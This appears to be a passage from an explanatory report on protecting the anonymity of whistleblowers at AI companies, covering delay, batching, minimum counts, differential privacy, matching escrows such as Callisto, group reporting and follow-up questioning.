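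Resisting was still hard for such small organisations. Encode had three staff, and Calvin told Field that free legal help had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, and Johnston was its only employee. When he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down. A charity may intend to protect its sources but be unable to afford a long court fight, so a reporter should ask whether it has a lawyer and what records it keeps.

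### When an intermediary exposes the reporter

An intermediary's most avoidable mistake is to send the employer a reporter's document and ask whether it is genuine, as The Intercept did with Reality Winner's. National Law Review's *Anonymous Whistleblowing to the SEC* warns that documents in an anonymous submission can expose the reporter even if her name isn't on the form. An intermediary can ask the company about the fact in his own words. If he is a lawyer writing to the SEC, he can describe which records to demand and keep her copy in his office.

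Hackers, careless staff and dishonest colleagues can also expose a name that an intermediary holds. Before taking a case, law firms usually check whether they already work for the other side, and this check may put the names of the client and the company in a database that many people at the firm can search. The engineer can ask the firm to check the company's name before she gives her own.

Once the lawyer takes the case, he has to keep the reporter's signed form, perhaps for years, because she can claim a reward only after the SEC has won. A thief who got hold of it would have her name, her signature and a full account of what she reported. A remote attacker, at least, could not reach a paper copy in a safe. AIWI keeps its Third Opinion conversations on its own encrypted server in Germany and deletes them after 21 days of inactivity, which leaves much less to steal.

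A careful intermediary reduces the total risk less when fewer people knew the fact. Suppose one intermediary has a 4 per cent chance of exposing a reporter, a more careful one has a 2 per cent chance, and the company might separately identify her from the content. If a former employee reported an exit agreement that hundreds of people had seen, the company might have a 1 per cent chance of identifying her from the content, so choosing the more careful intermediary would cut her total risk from about 5 per cent to 3. If the company had a 50 per cent chance of identifying the engineer from the content, the same choice would cut her total risk only from 52 per cent to 51.

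## When do delay, batching and minimum counts help?

Hotlines, regulators and survey firms can also try to hide a reporter by releasing a report later, releasing it together with others, or publishing figures only when the figures cover enough people. Each method helps only if it increases the number of people who could have made this particular report.

### Waiting until more people know

Delay helps if the fact spreads in the meantime. Suppose the company learns of the engineer's allegation a week after the omission, when one more colleague has heard about the omission and nine people could have made the report. If the company instead learns of the allegation after six months, 40 people know about the omission, because new staff have joined the team and others have moved elsewhere in the company and talked. The table keeps the earlier assumption that the engineer's objection makes her six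 times as likely as anyone else to be the source.

| When the company learns of the report | People who know the fact | The engineer, ignoring her objection | The engineer, given her objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 8 | 12.5% | 46% |
| After one week | 9 | 11% | 43% |
| After six months, if the fact has spread | 40 | 2.5% | 13% |
| After six months, if it hasn't | 8 | 12.5% | 46% |

If the company keeps the result to the same eight people, waiting gains her nothing. This is quite likely in a compartmentalised project.

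Even when the fact does spread, 13 per cent is probably too low. The 32 newcomers have had less time to report, and some may barely have noticed the problem. If each is half as likely to be the source as one of the engineer's original colleagues, her probability is 21 per cent. Waiting also helps less if the text shows when she wrote it. If she writes that the model's release is "next week", readers can rule out everyone who first opened the file after the release, and an access log may show who they are. If she quotes the director's comment, which only four people saw, her probability is 67 per cent however long she waits.

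Delay can also make the traces she leaves weaker evidence against her. In the earlier example, opening the test file the day before the report made her the main suspect, because her colleagues each opened it on only one working day in 60. If the company knows only that somebody wrote the report in the past six months, it has to consider about 125 working days. Each colleague has an 88 per cent chance of having opened the file at least once in that time, so her entry would hardly distinguish her from them.

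The timing that matters here is when the company learns of the report, so the engineer can tell the regulator at once and ask it to wait before approaching the company. This is better than delaying the report herself, because the regulator can then weigh the danger and decide how long it can safely wait.

Six months may be too long to wait. The model is already in use, and if it can help people break into computer networks, the delay that makes the reporter safer leaves the public at risk. The company might also delete the test records during the delay, although it might delete the access logs too, which would help protect her anonymity. Delay suits a report about an old exit agreement much better than one about a current danger.

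### Hiding when a report arrived

Batching means holding reports until several have come in and then passing them on together, which hides when each one arrived. If only three of the eight staff who know the fact could have been online when a report arrived, its arrival time would cut the company's list to three. A monthly batch would leave the list at eight. Batching can therefore stop the anonymity set from shrinking, but it can't make the set larger than the group of staff who know.

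Some anonymous email networks batch messages using computers called mixes. Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson compare several designs in *From a Trickle to a Flood*. A timed mix sends everything it holds at regular intervals, so in a quiet period a message can leave on its own. A hotline that forwards reports monthly has the same problem in any month when it receives only one.

A threshold mix waits until it has a set number of messages, say 100, before sending them out together. But an attacker can intercept a target message and send it into the mix with 99 of his own. He recognises his own when they come out, so the remaining one is the target.

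A pool mix makes that attack harder by keeping some messages back at random. In Serjantov and colleagues' example, the mix waits until it holds 160 messages, sends 100 of them and keeps 60 for the next round. Each message has a 62.5 per cent chance of leaving in any round, so it waits 1.6 rounds on average. An attacker has to send about 500 messages of his own before he can expect fewer than one of the original 60 to be left, and he still can't be sure when his target will leave. However, an unlucky message can wait a very long time. A hotline could keep back reports at random in the same way, but this would be hard to justify for an urgent report.

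Batching works much less well for someone who reports repeatedly under one alias. Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013), in *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, imagine a blogger, Alice, who exposes corruption in her local government. She always connects through Tor and never reveals who she is. A corrupt official guesses that the blogger is local and asks a friend at the town's internet provider to look up which customers were online when each post appeared. Thousands may have been online for any one post, but Alice is the only customer certain to have been online for all of them.

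This is called an intersection attack, because the attacker keeps only the people who appear on every list. Suppose there are 4,000 other customers and each is online half the time. About four of them remain after ten posts, and probably none after 15. Wolinsky and colleagues didn't know of a case exactly like Alice's, but they note that investigators exposed the affair between the CIA director David Petraeus and his biographer, Paula Broadwell, by comparing hotel guest lists, internet addresses and email accounts.

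The attack is faster in a team of eight. If each of the engineer's seven colleagues is away for one report in three, then after five reports, on average, fewer than one colleague could have sent all five.

Periods of silence also provide clues. Suppose the company has narrowed its list to two people, and messages appear under the alias in about half of all weeks. If none appear during three weeks when the first person is at work and the second is on holiday, the probability that the alias belongs to the second person rises from 50 to 89 per cent.

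Mathewson and Dingledine (2005), in *Practical Traffic Analysis*, show that someone who watches a network for long enough can still learn whom a user regularly writes to, even when the network uses pool mixes. Wolinsky and colleagues propose a system called Buddies, which tracks who is online and can block a post that would leave its author hidden among too few users. Users can also choose to post only once a day, which hides them among everyone who connects that day. But if everyone else leaves for good, Buddies has to either expose the last user or block her posts permanently.

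Wolinsky and colleagues also assume that users don't reveal their identity in what they write. But each further report from the engineer may contain another fact that only some of her colleagues knew, so it is better for her to put everything in one report if she can.

### Minimum counts and subtraction

A minimum-count threshold allows figures or reports to be released only when they cover at least a set number of people or cases. Statistical offices use such thresholds because a table cell that covers a single firm would reveal that firm's figures, and employers use them in staff surveys. The survey company Culture Amp's *Confidentiality protections in reporting* gives the example of a minimum of five, below which the software hides a group's results.

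Subtraction can defeat a rule like this. Suppose a company announces that its staff raised 12 safety concerns last year, 11 of them outside the evaluations team. It withholds the evaluations figure because it never publishes figures below three. Anyone can subtract 11 from 12 and find that the withheld figure is 1. The engineer's manager then learns that somebody in a team of eight has raised a concern, and he may start asking who.

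The usual solution is to withhold a second figure as well.

| Team | Concerns raised | Published if the company withholds one figure | Published if it withholds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Operations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 | Withheld |
| Evaluations | 1 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With two figures missing, a reader can work out only that infrastructure and evaluations raised four concerns between them. The company also has to stop publishing the subtotal of 11. Even then, an infrastructure manager who knows that his own team raised three can work out that evaluations raised one. If the company updates its total every month, a rise from 11 to 12 also shows the month in which the latest concern came in.

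Averages have the same weakness. Suppose a team of six gives its managers an average score of 4.0 out of 5, and the five members who have been there for over a year give an average of 4.6. Both results meet a minimum count of five. But the six scores add up to 24 and the five to 23, so the newest member gave a 1. Culture Amp offers extra protection against indirect identification and leaves each employer to weigh that protection against the usefulness of the results.

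Differential privacy is a more rigorous defence. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, so that nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's data was included. Formally, a method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The company chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.69, *e*ᵋ is about 2, so any published figure is at most twice as likely if the engineer raised a concern as if she didn't. A manager who thought there was a 12.5 per cent chance that she had raised one could increase that estimate to at most 22 per cent after seeing the figure. The protection weakens as the company publishes more figures that include her concern. With 12 such figures, each with fresh noise, the factor of 2 could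 grow to as much as 4,096.

Differential privacy can protect a count of concerns, but not a specific allegation. It requires the published result to be almost as likely without the engineer's report as with it. If she is the only person who reported the missing test result, a system that met this requirement would almost never publish her allegation, unless it also made up similar ones. Adding noise to a count might change 12 to 11, which is nearly as useful, but adding noise to an allegation would make it false.

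### Five reports can still have few possible authors

A hotline might apply a minimum of five by waiting until it has five reports and releasing them together. Suppose one is the engineer's, and the others concern an exit agreement that 200 people have seen, expenses fraud that 60 could have noticed, a bullying manager with a staff of 30, and a security flaw known to three people. The batch meets the minimum, but the engineer's report still has eight possible authors and the one about the flaw still has three, because people who knew only about the other matters could not have written either report.

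The threshold should therefore count the possible authors of each report. Culture Amp's rule for written comments comes close because it counts the people in a group who answered the survey, not the comments. If five people responded and only one wrote a comment, any of the five could have written it. But if the comment mentions something only two of them knew, there are two possible authors. An escrow that holds a report until a second person makes a matching one counts reports, so its threshold doesn't by itself increase the number of people who know the fact.

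Free text needs human judgement as well as minimum counts. The US Census Bureau spent nearly a year developing separate guidelines for releasing qualitative research, according to *Issue Paper on Disclosure Review for Information Products with Qualitative Research Findings* (Pascale, Willimack and colleagues, 2020).

If the hotline released a report only when at least ten people could have written it, it would release the reports about expenses, bullying and the exit agreement, and hold back those about the missing test result and the security flaw. This rule would protect reporters, but the reports it held back may be the most serious ones.

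### What safety schemes publish in small communities

CHIRP, a British charity, takes confidential safety reports from aviation staff who don't want their employer or the regulator to know who they are. It removes personal details, workplaces and locations from each report before its expert advisers see it, and passes nothing on without the reporter's consent.

CHIRP accepted 489 safety reports and published 103 in its newsletters during the year covered by its *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024). It selects reports mainly for what readers can learn from them, so most of the rest were probably left out for reasons other than anonymity. But when it couldn't disguise a report well enough, it raised only the general issue in an editorial. CHIRP also says that confidentiality stops it from citing many of the specific improvements it has brought about.

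Publication also comes late. CHIRP may publish a report once it has dealt with the problem, according to CHIRP's *Reporting Types*, and the newsletter for airline staff comes out four times a year. The delay hides the timing from other readers, but it does less to hide the reporter from the airline, because CHIRP may already have sent the airline a disguised version of the report to investigate.

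Two reports in CHIRP's *Air Transport Edition ATFB 156* (2025) show how much the amount of detail can vary. In one, a pilot complains that an airline schedules such long duties on a Canary Islands route that crews can finish them only if the captain uses discretion to exceed the normal limit. CHIRP hid the airline's and airport's names but kept the details that the flight arrived 28 minutes early and the crew exceeded the limit by five minutes. The airline could probably find the flight from those figures, and few pilots were on it. But the pilot had already complained to the airline and got no reply, so there may have been little left to hide from it.

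The other report says that NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, too often waits for proof that something is unsafe. It describes no particular incident. This hid the reporter well, because a great many controllers could have written it, but it left NATS little to investigate. NATS replied that it was "not entirely certain" which procedures or projects the reporter meant and offered to talk directly, but the reporter declined. CHIRP's advisers decided that the report made a philosophical point rather than identifying a specific hazard.

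CIRAS, which runs a similar service for rail and other transport workers in Britain and Ireland, has a clearer rule for small workplaces. It leaves out job titles, and names a location only if enough people work there to hide the reporter. The location rule is a minimum count of possible reporters, although the analyst has to judge how many is enough. If the reporter has already complained elsewhere, CIRAS asks how they put it and words the new report differently. This makes it harder for a manager to match the two texts, but it doesn't help if the manager remembers who complained.

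When leaving out details isn't enough to protect the reporter's identity, CIRAS doesn't take the concern to the company. According to CIRAS's *Protecting your identity*, the analyst will tell the reporter this and suggest other ways to speak up. CIRAS also doesn't accept some categories of concern, including bullying cases where someone might be identifiable. When it sends a report, the company may not get all the information it wants, which CIRAS admits can be frustrating.

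Under this rule, an analyst would probably decline to pass on the engineer's allegation, since any wording that describes the missing test result leaves eight or fewer possible sources. A rail worker can often avoid the problem, because a report about unsafe ladders is useful even if it doesn't name the depot. CIRAS can also be strict because someone it turns away can still go to a regulator or a whistleblowing service. If a regulator refused every report of a fact that only a few people knew, many reporters would have nowhere else to go.

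The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *REPCON* scheme, which covers rail safety, gives the reporter a say in this judgement. Staff remove personal details from her report and send her the new text, which she must authorise before they take it further. She can then catch an identifying detail that they missed.

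## Is it safer to report as a group?

Most of these schemes deal with one reporter at a time. But others among the eight may share the engineer's worry about the missing test result, and several of them could report it together anonymously. This would make each of them easier to identify. If *k* of the *n* people who knew a fact report it, and the company knows *k* but has no other evidence, the probability that any given person among the *n* took part is *k*/*n*.

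| How many of the eight report | Any one of them, with no other evidence | The engineer, given her objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 46% |
| 2 | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 86% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The last column keeps the assumption that her objection makes her six times as likely as anyone else to report. Of the 70 possible groups of four, 35 include her, and each of those is six times as likely as a group without her. The probability that she took part is therefore 6/7, or 86 per cent.

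Reporting as a group adds credibility and gives some protection from retaliation. Four matching accounts are harder to dismiss as one person's grudge or misunderstanding. A company that fired four of the eight people who understand its network-intrusion tests would also struggle to replace them and to explain the timing. These difficulties won't deter every employer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on the same day in October 2026, although it says they had broken its rules.

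The group can keep some of this credibility without telling the company how many people reported. The regulator needs to know that four people support the allegation, but it can ask the company for the test records without mentioning the group.

A larger group is also more likely to make a mistake. If each member has a 20 per cent chance of carelessly leaving a trace, the chance that at least one of four does so is 59 per cent. Anyone the company catches could then name the other members they know.

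### Asking colleagues to join

To form a group, somebody has to ask first. When the engineer asks a colleague whether he would sign a report to the regulator, he learns what she intends before he has committed himself. If he says no, he still knows her plan, and if the company later investigates, he can give it direct evidence against her, which is much stronger than an old objection in a meeting.

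If she has to ask five colleagues to find three who will join, and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling a manager, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. Asking only close friends would reduce this risk, but she may not have three close friends among the seven.

Many of her colleagues may be willing to report if others do, but they may all be waiting for somebody else to ask. They need a way to offer to report together that keeps each offer secret until somebody else has made the same one.

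### Holding a report until another one matches it

An information escrow is a service that holds a report and releases it only when a condition is met, such as a second matching report. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed using one mainly for sexual harassment at universities, where victims often hesitate to be the first to accuse someone. It would work as follows:

1. A victim deposits an allegation with the escrow agent, who keeps it secret.
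2. The agent waits for a set number of other allegations against the same person.
3. If they arrive, the agent sends them all to the authorities together. If they don't, nobody sees the first one.

A depositor doesn't know whether her allegation is the first or the one that triggers the release. This makes the allegations more credible, because depositors who aren't colluding can't be copying an earlier accusation they have heard about. Ayres and Unkovic would let a victim change her mind and complain directly at any time.

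They simulated the proposal for professors who each harass between one and four students. If one victim in ten would complain without an escrow, offering an escrow raised a harasser's chance of facing an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. If seven in ten would complain anyway, it lowered that chance from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent, because some victims who would have complained openly used the escrow instead. They chose the simulation's values partly by asking professors and students informally, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

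More seriously, 74 per cent of the deposits in the first simulation were never matched. This rose to 97.1 per cent when the escrow required three allegations instead of two.

The size of the pool matters just as much for a safety report. The values in the first simulation imply that each victim has a 14 per cent chance of making a deposit, and the table uses the same figure for the engineer's colleagues.

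| People who know the fact, including her | Her report never matches, if it needs one more | Her report never matches, if it needs two more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 98% |
| 8 | 35% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 2% |

The true rate for AI staff could be very different. If she worked in a team of eight and each of her colleagues had a 5 per cent chance of making a deposit, her report would go unmatched 70 per cent of the time, even if one other deposit were enough for a match.

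An unmatched report keeps her safe but does nothing to reduce the danger. She would do well to set a deadline for a match, after which she either reports alone or decides not to report. If the escrow finds one match, the company still has the same eight suspects, two of whom are now reporters.

### Matching without anyone reading the reports

An ordinary escrow agent can read every deposit, so an intruder, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose reports that never matched. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe a way to avoid this. Callisto is a US non-profit that matches people who have accused the same person of sexual assault or harassment. Slightly simplified, its system works like this:

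1. A user enters something that uniquely identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media address, along with her own details.
2. Her browser and a Callisto server together turn the identifier into a random-looking value. The server never learns the identifier, but the same identifier always produces the same value.
3. That value defines a straight line. The point where the line crosses the vertical axis is a secret key, which the browser uses to encrypt her details. It then deposits the encrypted details and one other point on the line.
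4. If another user names the same person, her browser deposits a different point on the same line. Two points determine a line, so they reveal the key.
5. A Callisto lawyer sees only limited information, such as the type of misconduct and the user's state, and assigns each user an outside lawyer.
6. Each outside lawyer decrypts his own client's details, contacts her and discusses what she wants to do. He can put the users in touch with each other if that seems appropriate.

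For example, suppose the line is *y* = 3*x* + 40, so the key is 40. One user deposits the point (2, 46) and the other deposits (5, 55). The first point alone is compatible with any key, because a line through it can have any slope. Together the points give a slope of 9/3 = 3, and so a key of 46 − 3 × 2 = 40. The real system uses much larger numbers.

Phone numbers are easy to guess, so without the server's part in step 2, a thief who had copied the database could try every number until one matched.

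No Callisto employee can decrypt identifying details, so a subpoena to Callisto would produce only unreadable data. The outside lawyers can decrypt the details after a match, but attorney–client privilege should protect what they learn.

Callisto also has a large pool of potential users. According to Callisto's *Our Impact*, it has been open to every US college since autumn 2023, and people in 49 states have created accounts. Some matches have connected survivors on opposite coasts, who probably wouldn't have found each other otherwise. The engineer, by contrast, can already name everyone who could match her report, so an escrow would only tell her which of them was willing to report.

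### Psst's digital safe

Psst, the non-profit that worked with Harvard on anonymous proof of employment, runs a "digital safe" for whistleblowers in general. As Trapp describes the prototype, an AI company employee's report would go through these steps:

1. She proves that she works for the company and labels her report with the company and a subject, such as "fraud".
2. Her device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient can read it. The recipient might be Psst, a lawyer or a journalist.
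3. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations.
4. When enough reports have the same label, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
5. The recipient needs fragments from only some of the servers to rebuild and decrypt the reports, so one faulty or dishonest server can't block a release.

A single dishonest server can't release a report early either. If enough servers worked together to release one, they would have only the encrypted text, and the reporter would be exposed only if the recipient was also involved.

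Trapp gives no figures for reports from AI companies. Their number matters because a safe with only one report from each company would never open. The idea may work best when many employees have each seen part of a problem. Ed Pierson, who blew the whistle on Boeing's 737 MAX and sits on Psst's board, thinks connecting with other employees could have revealed a fuller picture sooner.

Callisto can match phone numbers exactly, but two people may label the same safety problem differently. If the engineer files her report under "network-intrusion tests" and a colleague files his under "misleading publications", the safe won't match them. A broad label such as "safety" would match more reports, but some would be unrelated. If the other report were about a broken fire door, the safe would open and the engineer would be the only source for the missing test, which is what she wanted to avoid. Ayres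 and Unkovic suggest that deciding whether two allegations are similar enough may be an escrow's hardest task.

A disloyal colleague can cause worse problems. Suppose one of the engineer's seven colleagues who know the fact thinks somebody is about to report the omission, and deposits a matching report to find out. He works for the company and knows the fact, so he would pass both checks. If a lawyer then contacts him about a match, he learns that at least one of the other seven has reported. If only one has, each is 14 per cent likely to be the reporter before he considers any other evidence. If he remembers the engineer's objection, he will put her chance at 50 per cent. If the lawyer introduces them, he will learn who the reporter is.

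Requiring a third report would stop one disloyal colleague from opening the safe when only the engineer had used it, but it would make a genuine match much less likely. A better precaution is for the recipient to talk to each person separately, as Callisto's lawyers do, and to contact the regulator without telling the others whether there was a match.

### Journalists and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

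A journalist can act as a less formal escrow. Each source talks to the journalist alone, and the journalist publishes once enough sources have talked. The sources don't have to recruit one another or learn one another's names. But if the journalist calls the other seven to confirm the engineer's account, they all learn that somebody has talked, and any of them could tell the company.

Much of the anonymous reporting from AI companies seems to happen this way. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 cases related to AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, most of which became public through the press. The number of insiders varied widely:

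| Case | Insiders, as AIWI describes them |
|---|---|
| Meta's rules let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | One Meta employee |
| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days | Eight people familiar with the testing, including one tester |
| xAI's chatbot Grok produced child sexual abuse material in some cases | More than 30 current and former annotation workers |

The Meta case suggests that one person can be enough if the evidence is good. The story was based on a 200-page internal document, which Meta confirmed was genuine and then revised. A regulator could check the engineer's report against the test records, so she has less need for colleagues to confirm it.

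More than 30 annotation workers could describe what users asked Grok for because their job included seeing such requests. Each was presumably one of many people who could have done so. Too few people knew about the engineer's omission for a group of that size to have reported it.

The collection is useful for examples but can't show how often group reporting works. AIWI says in its announcement that it reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of which involve named whistleblowers. It relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm anything. If a company identified a group before anyone published the group's story, the case would probably not appear in the collection.

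Some of the sources weren't AI company staff either, including a former Pentagon contracting official and, in a case about Anthropic's military contract, senior government officials. Other cases, such as slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres, have little to do with safety. The announcement gives totals of six cases at OpenAI and five at xAI, but the case list has seven and six.

### Open letters

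People who sign an open letter usually have an opinion in common rather than a secret. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

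| | Right to Warn | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Named | 7 | 867 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had risen to more than 1,200 by the next day. Signing was probably not very risky. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed by name, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces a supportive statement from OpenAI. Still, almost a quarter of the signatories preferred to stay anonymous. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed two months later, had signed by name, but she was one of 330 signatories from OpenAI, so her signature does little to explain her dismissal.

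The organisers of a public letter may still know who signed it anonymously. A letter from Google and OpenAI staff supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon had over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that all the signatories were verified as current employees. An organiser who verifies someone from a staff pass or a work email address learns their name. The Right to Warn letter doesn't explain how its six anonymous signatories proved where they had worked.

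Readers can also rule out anyone who signed by name when guessing who the anonymous signatories are. This hardly matters in a company of thousands. But if three of the eight who knew signed a report by name and a fourth signed anonymously, each of the remaining five would have a 20 per cent chance of being the fourth.

How well an anonymous signature protects the signer depends mostly on what the letter claims. Suppose four employees of the company in the example sign anonymously, and the company knows only who could have made the claim.

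| What the four sign | Who could have signed it | Chance that a given person did |
|---|---|---|
| "AI companies need a way to slow down" | 4,000 employees | 0.1% |
| "Our safety tests are too rushed" | 200 research staff | 2% |
| "The company left a network-intrusion result out of its safety report" | The eight | 50% |

A statement that thousands of people can safely sign may give an investigator nothing to check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the Right to Warn letter for this on the day it appeared. The only specific allegation it found in the accompanying news coverage was about a Microsoft product test, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer also noted that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might have stopped them from saying more.

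The engineer could use a general letter to ask for a specific remedy. If 100 research staff asked the company to publish a list of every dangerous-capability test it had run, she could sign by name without revealing that she knew of an omitted test. A complete list would include the network-intrusion test. The company could refuse or leave the test out again, but then more people would have reason to ask about it.

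### What US law does for people who act together

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on union rights, also protects employees who don't belong to a union. Section 7 gives them the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which means acting together over matters such as pay or working conditions. An employer generally may not fire them for it. An employee who tries to persuade colleagues to act together can also be protected, so the law may cover the engineer when she asks her colleagues to join her.

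The Act is less certain to cover her report. A group that objects to a confidentiality agreement or to retaliation is clearly concerned with its own working conditions, whereas the missing test result mainly endangers the public. The group would have a better case if the company had ordered them to approve a safety report they knew was misleading. As with other retaliation claims, they would also normally have to show that the company at least suspected they had acted together.

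The Act doesn't cover supervisors. It defines them, whatever their job title, by their authority to use independent judgement in doing things such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing other employees. A senior researcher who only gives advice may count as an employee, while a team leader who decides who does what may count as a supervisor. If two of four reporters were supervisors, the Act might protect only the other two, leaving the supervisors to rely on whistleblower laws.

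## How can investigators ask follow-up questions without exposing the reporter?

The regulator will probably want to know more, whether one of the eight reports the missing test result or four do. A report that leaves out details to protect its author may be too vague to check, but each detail she adds later can rule out some of her colleagues as the author. When the regulator uses what it has learned to question the company, every question reveals part of the report.

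Suppose the engineer has sent the version that any of the eight could have written, and the regulator asks how she knows that the company left the result out on purpose. If she replies that she saw the director's comment in the draft, only four people could have given that answer. If the regulator then asks whether she was in the room when the director explained his decision, and she says yes, that leaves two people, because only one of the other three was there. If the company saw both answers, its estimate of the probability that she is the reporter would rise from 46 to 67 and then to 86 per cent, assuming as before that her objection makes her six times as likely as anyone else.

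A safer question would be, "What do the company's records call this test?" All eight would give the same answer, so it wouldn't help anyone tell them apart, and the regulator would learn which records to ask for. Before sending any question, investigators can check whether all eight would answer it the same way. They should also consider what "I don't know" would reveal. If the regulator asks which tasks the model failed and the engineer can't say, she probably didn't run the test.

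This problem is common. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), which models a leak as a game between a source and the people trying to stop her, warns website designers that most whistleblowers have "tiny anonymity sets", meaning that only a few people could be the source.

### Message boxes

A hotline can leave its questions in a message box that the reporter opens with her case number and password. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, sets out how such a message box should work:

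- The system generates a random passphrase, because a reporter who chose her own might pick one that was weak or that identified her.
- Investigators leave messages in the box, and the system deletes them after a set time.
- Investigators allow a reasonable period for a reply and never ask for one at a particular time, so the reporter can choose a safe moment.
- At least three investigators handle each case, and the system decrypts a report only when all of them have logged in.

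The last rule stops one dishonest investigator from reading a report alone, although it also means that at least three people see every detail.

Young cites research in which people became suspicious of someone who took unexpectedly long to answer a message. An investigator could easily misjudge a careful reporter the same way, since she may check the box only every two weeks, from a different café each time. The two can avoid this by agreeing at the start how often she will check.

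Young proposes software that analyses a reporter's messages for signs of deception, to make up for the investigator not knowing who wrote them. This seems unwise because it would encourage investigators to ask for longer answers in the reporter's own words, which is also what they would need to identify her from her writing style.

*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) tested whether investigators take anonymous whistleblowers more seriously when the two sides can exchange messages. In an online experiment, investigators judged simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. When the whistleblower could only send a report, investigators found an anonymous one less credible than a named one. When the two sides could exchange messages, the difference was not statistically significant. Investigators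 also allocated similar amounts to investigating anonymous and named reports.

This is encouraging, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there was none. And the experiment measured what investigators thought of the reporter, not whether they could establish the facts. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, helped fund the experiment.

### How often do anonymous reports hold up?

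NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest collection of figures, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, investigators confirmed, at least in part, 50 per cent of named reports and 34 per cent of anonymous ones. The anonymous figure has barely changed since 2022. NAVEX sells the reporting systems that supply the data, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The organisations also decide for themselves whether an allegation against them was true.

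The percentages leave out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which are probably the cases where being unable to question the reporter mattered most. If an organisation received 100 anonymous reports and closed 30 for this reason, a rate of 34 per cent would apply only to the other 70, so it would have confirmed about 24.

But some of the gap probably comes from what people report anonymously. Only 8 per cent of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74 per cent of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, the figures were 40 and 32 per cent. A data breach usually leaves records that an investigator can check, as the missing test result does, but a discriminatory remark may leave none.

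Figures by channel also suggest that anonymity isn't the main obstacle. In the median organisation, 71 per cent of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50 per cent of telephone reports, yet investigators confirmed a larger share of the web reports (39 per cent against 33).

Most anonymous reporters never use the message box, so they don't see any questions an investigator leaves there. In NAVEX's median organisation, 31 per cent returned to the system at least once, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent.

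### Why managers want the name

The law firm Freshfields (2023) found that 61 per cent of managers in UK financial services thought it important to know a whistleblower's identity, up from 26 per cent in 2020. The survey covered over 2,500 people across 13 industries and five regions, so UK financial managers were presumably a small part of the sample and the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The increase is still surprising, given the Barclays case and British regulators' requirement that these firms accept anonymous reports.

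Freshfields suggests several reasons why managers might want to know who the reporter is. Some may doubt her motives and want to judge her credibility, which Freshfields says the regulatory framework wouldn't support. Others may be unable to investigate because the report is vague and the channel gives them no way to reply. A manager may also want to protect the reporter, for example by moving her away from the person she has accused. That is a good reason, but if she were suddenly moved to another desk in a team of eight, everyone would know who had reported.

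Even when the reporter answers every message, the hardest problem Freshfields describes remains. The person she accuses may recognise her from the full allegation, but may be unable to respond properly to a vague summary. Freshfields offers no general solution, but it warns firms that any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, whatever the motive, could seriously harm their reputation and their standing with regulators.

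### NASA asks first and removes the name afterwards

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency NASA has run since 1976, lets investigators know the reporter's name for a short time. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker describes a hazard or mistake on a form. The top section, called the identification strip, asks for a name, an address and telephone numbers.
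2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If the danger is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. If the report needs fuller analysis, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify it.
4. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter as proof that she filed the report.
5. The final version goes into a public database, combined with any other reports of the same event, and NASA destroys the original.

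NASA uses the same order for its confidential reporting system for railway staff.

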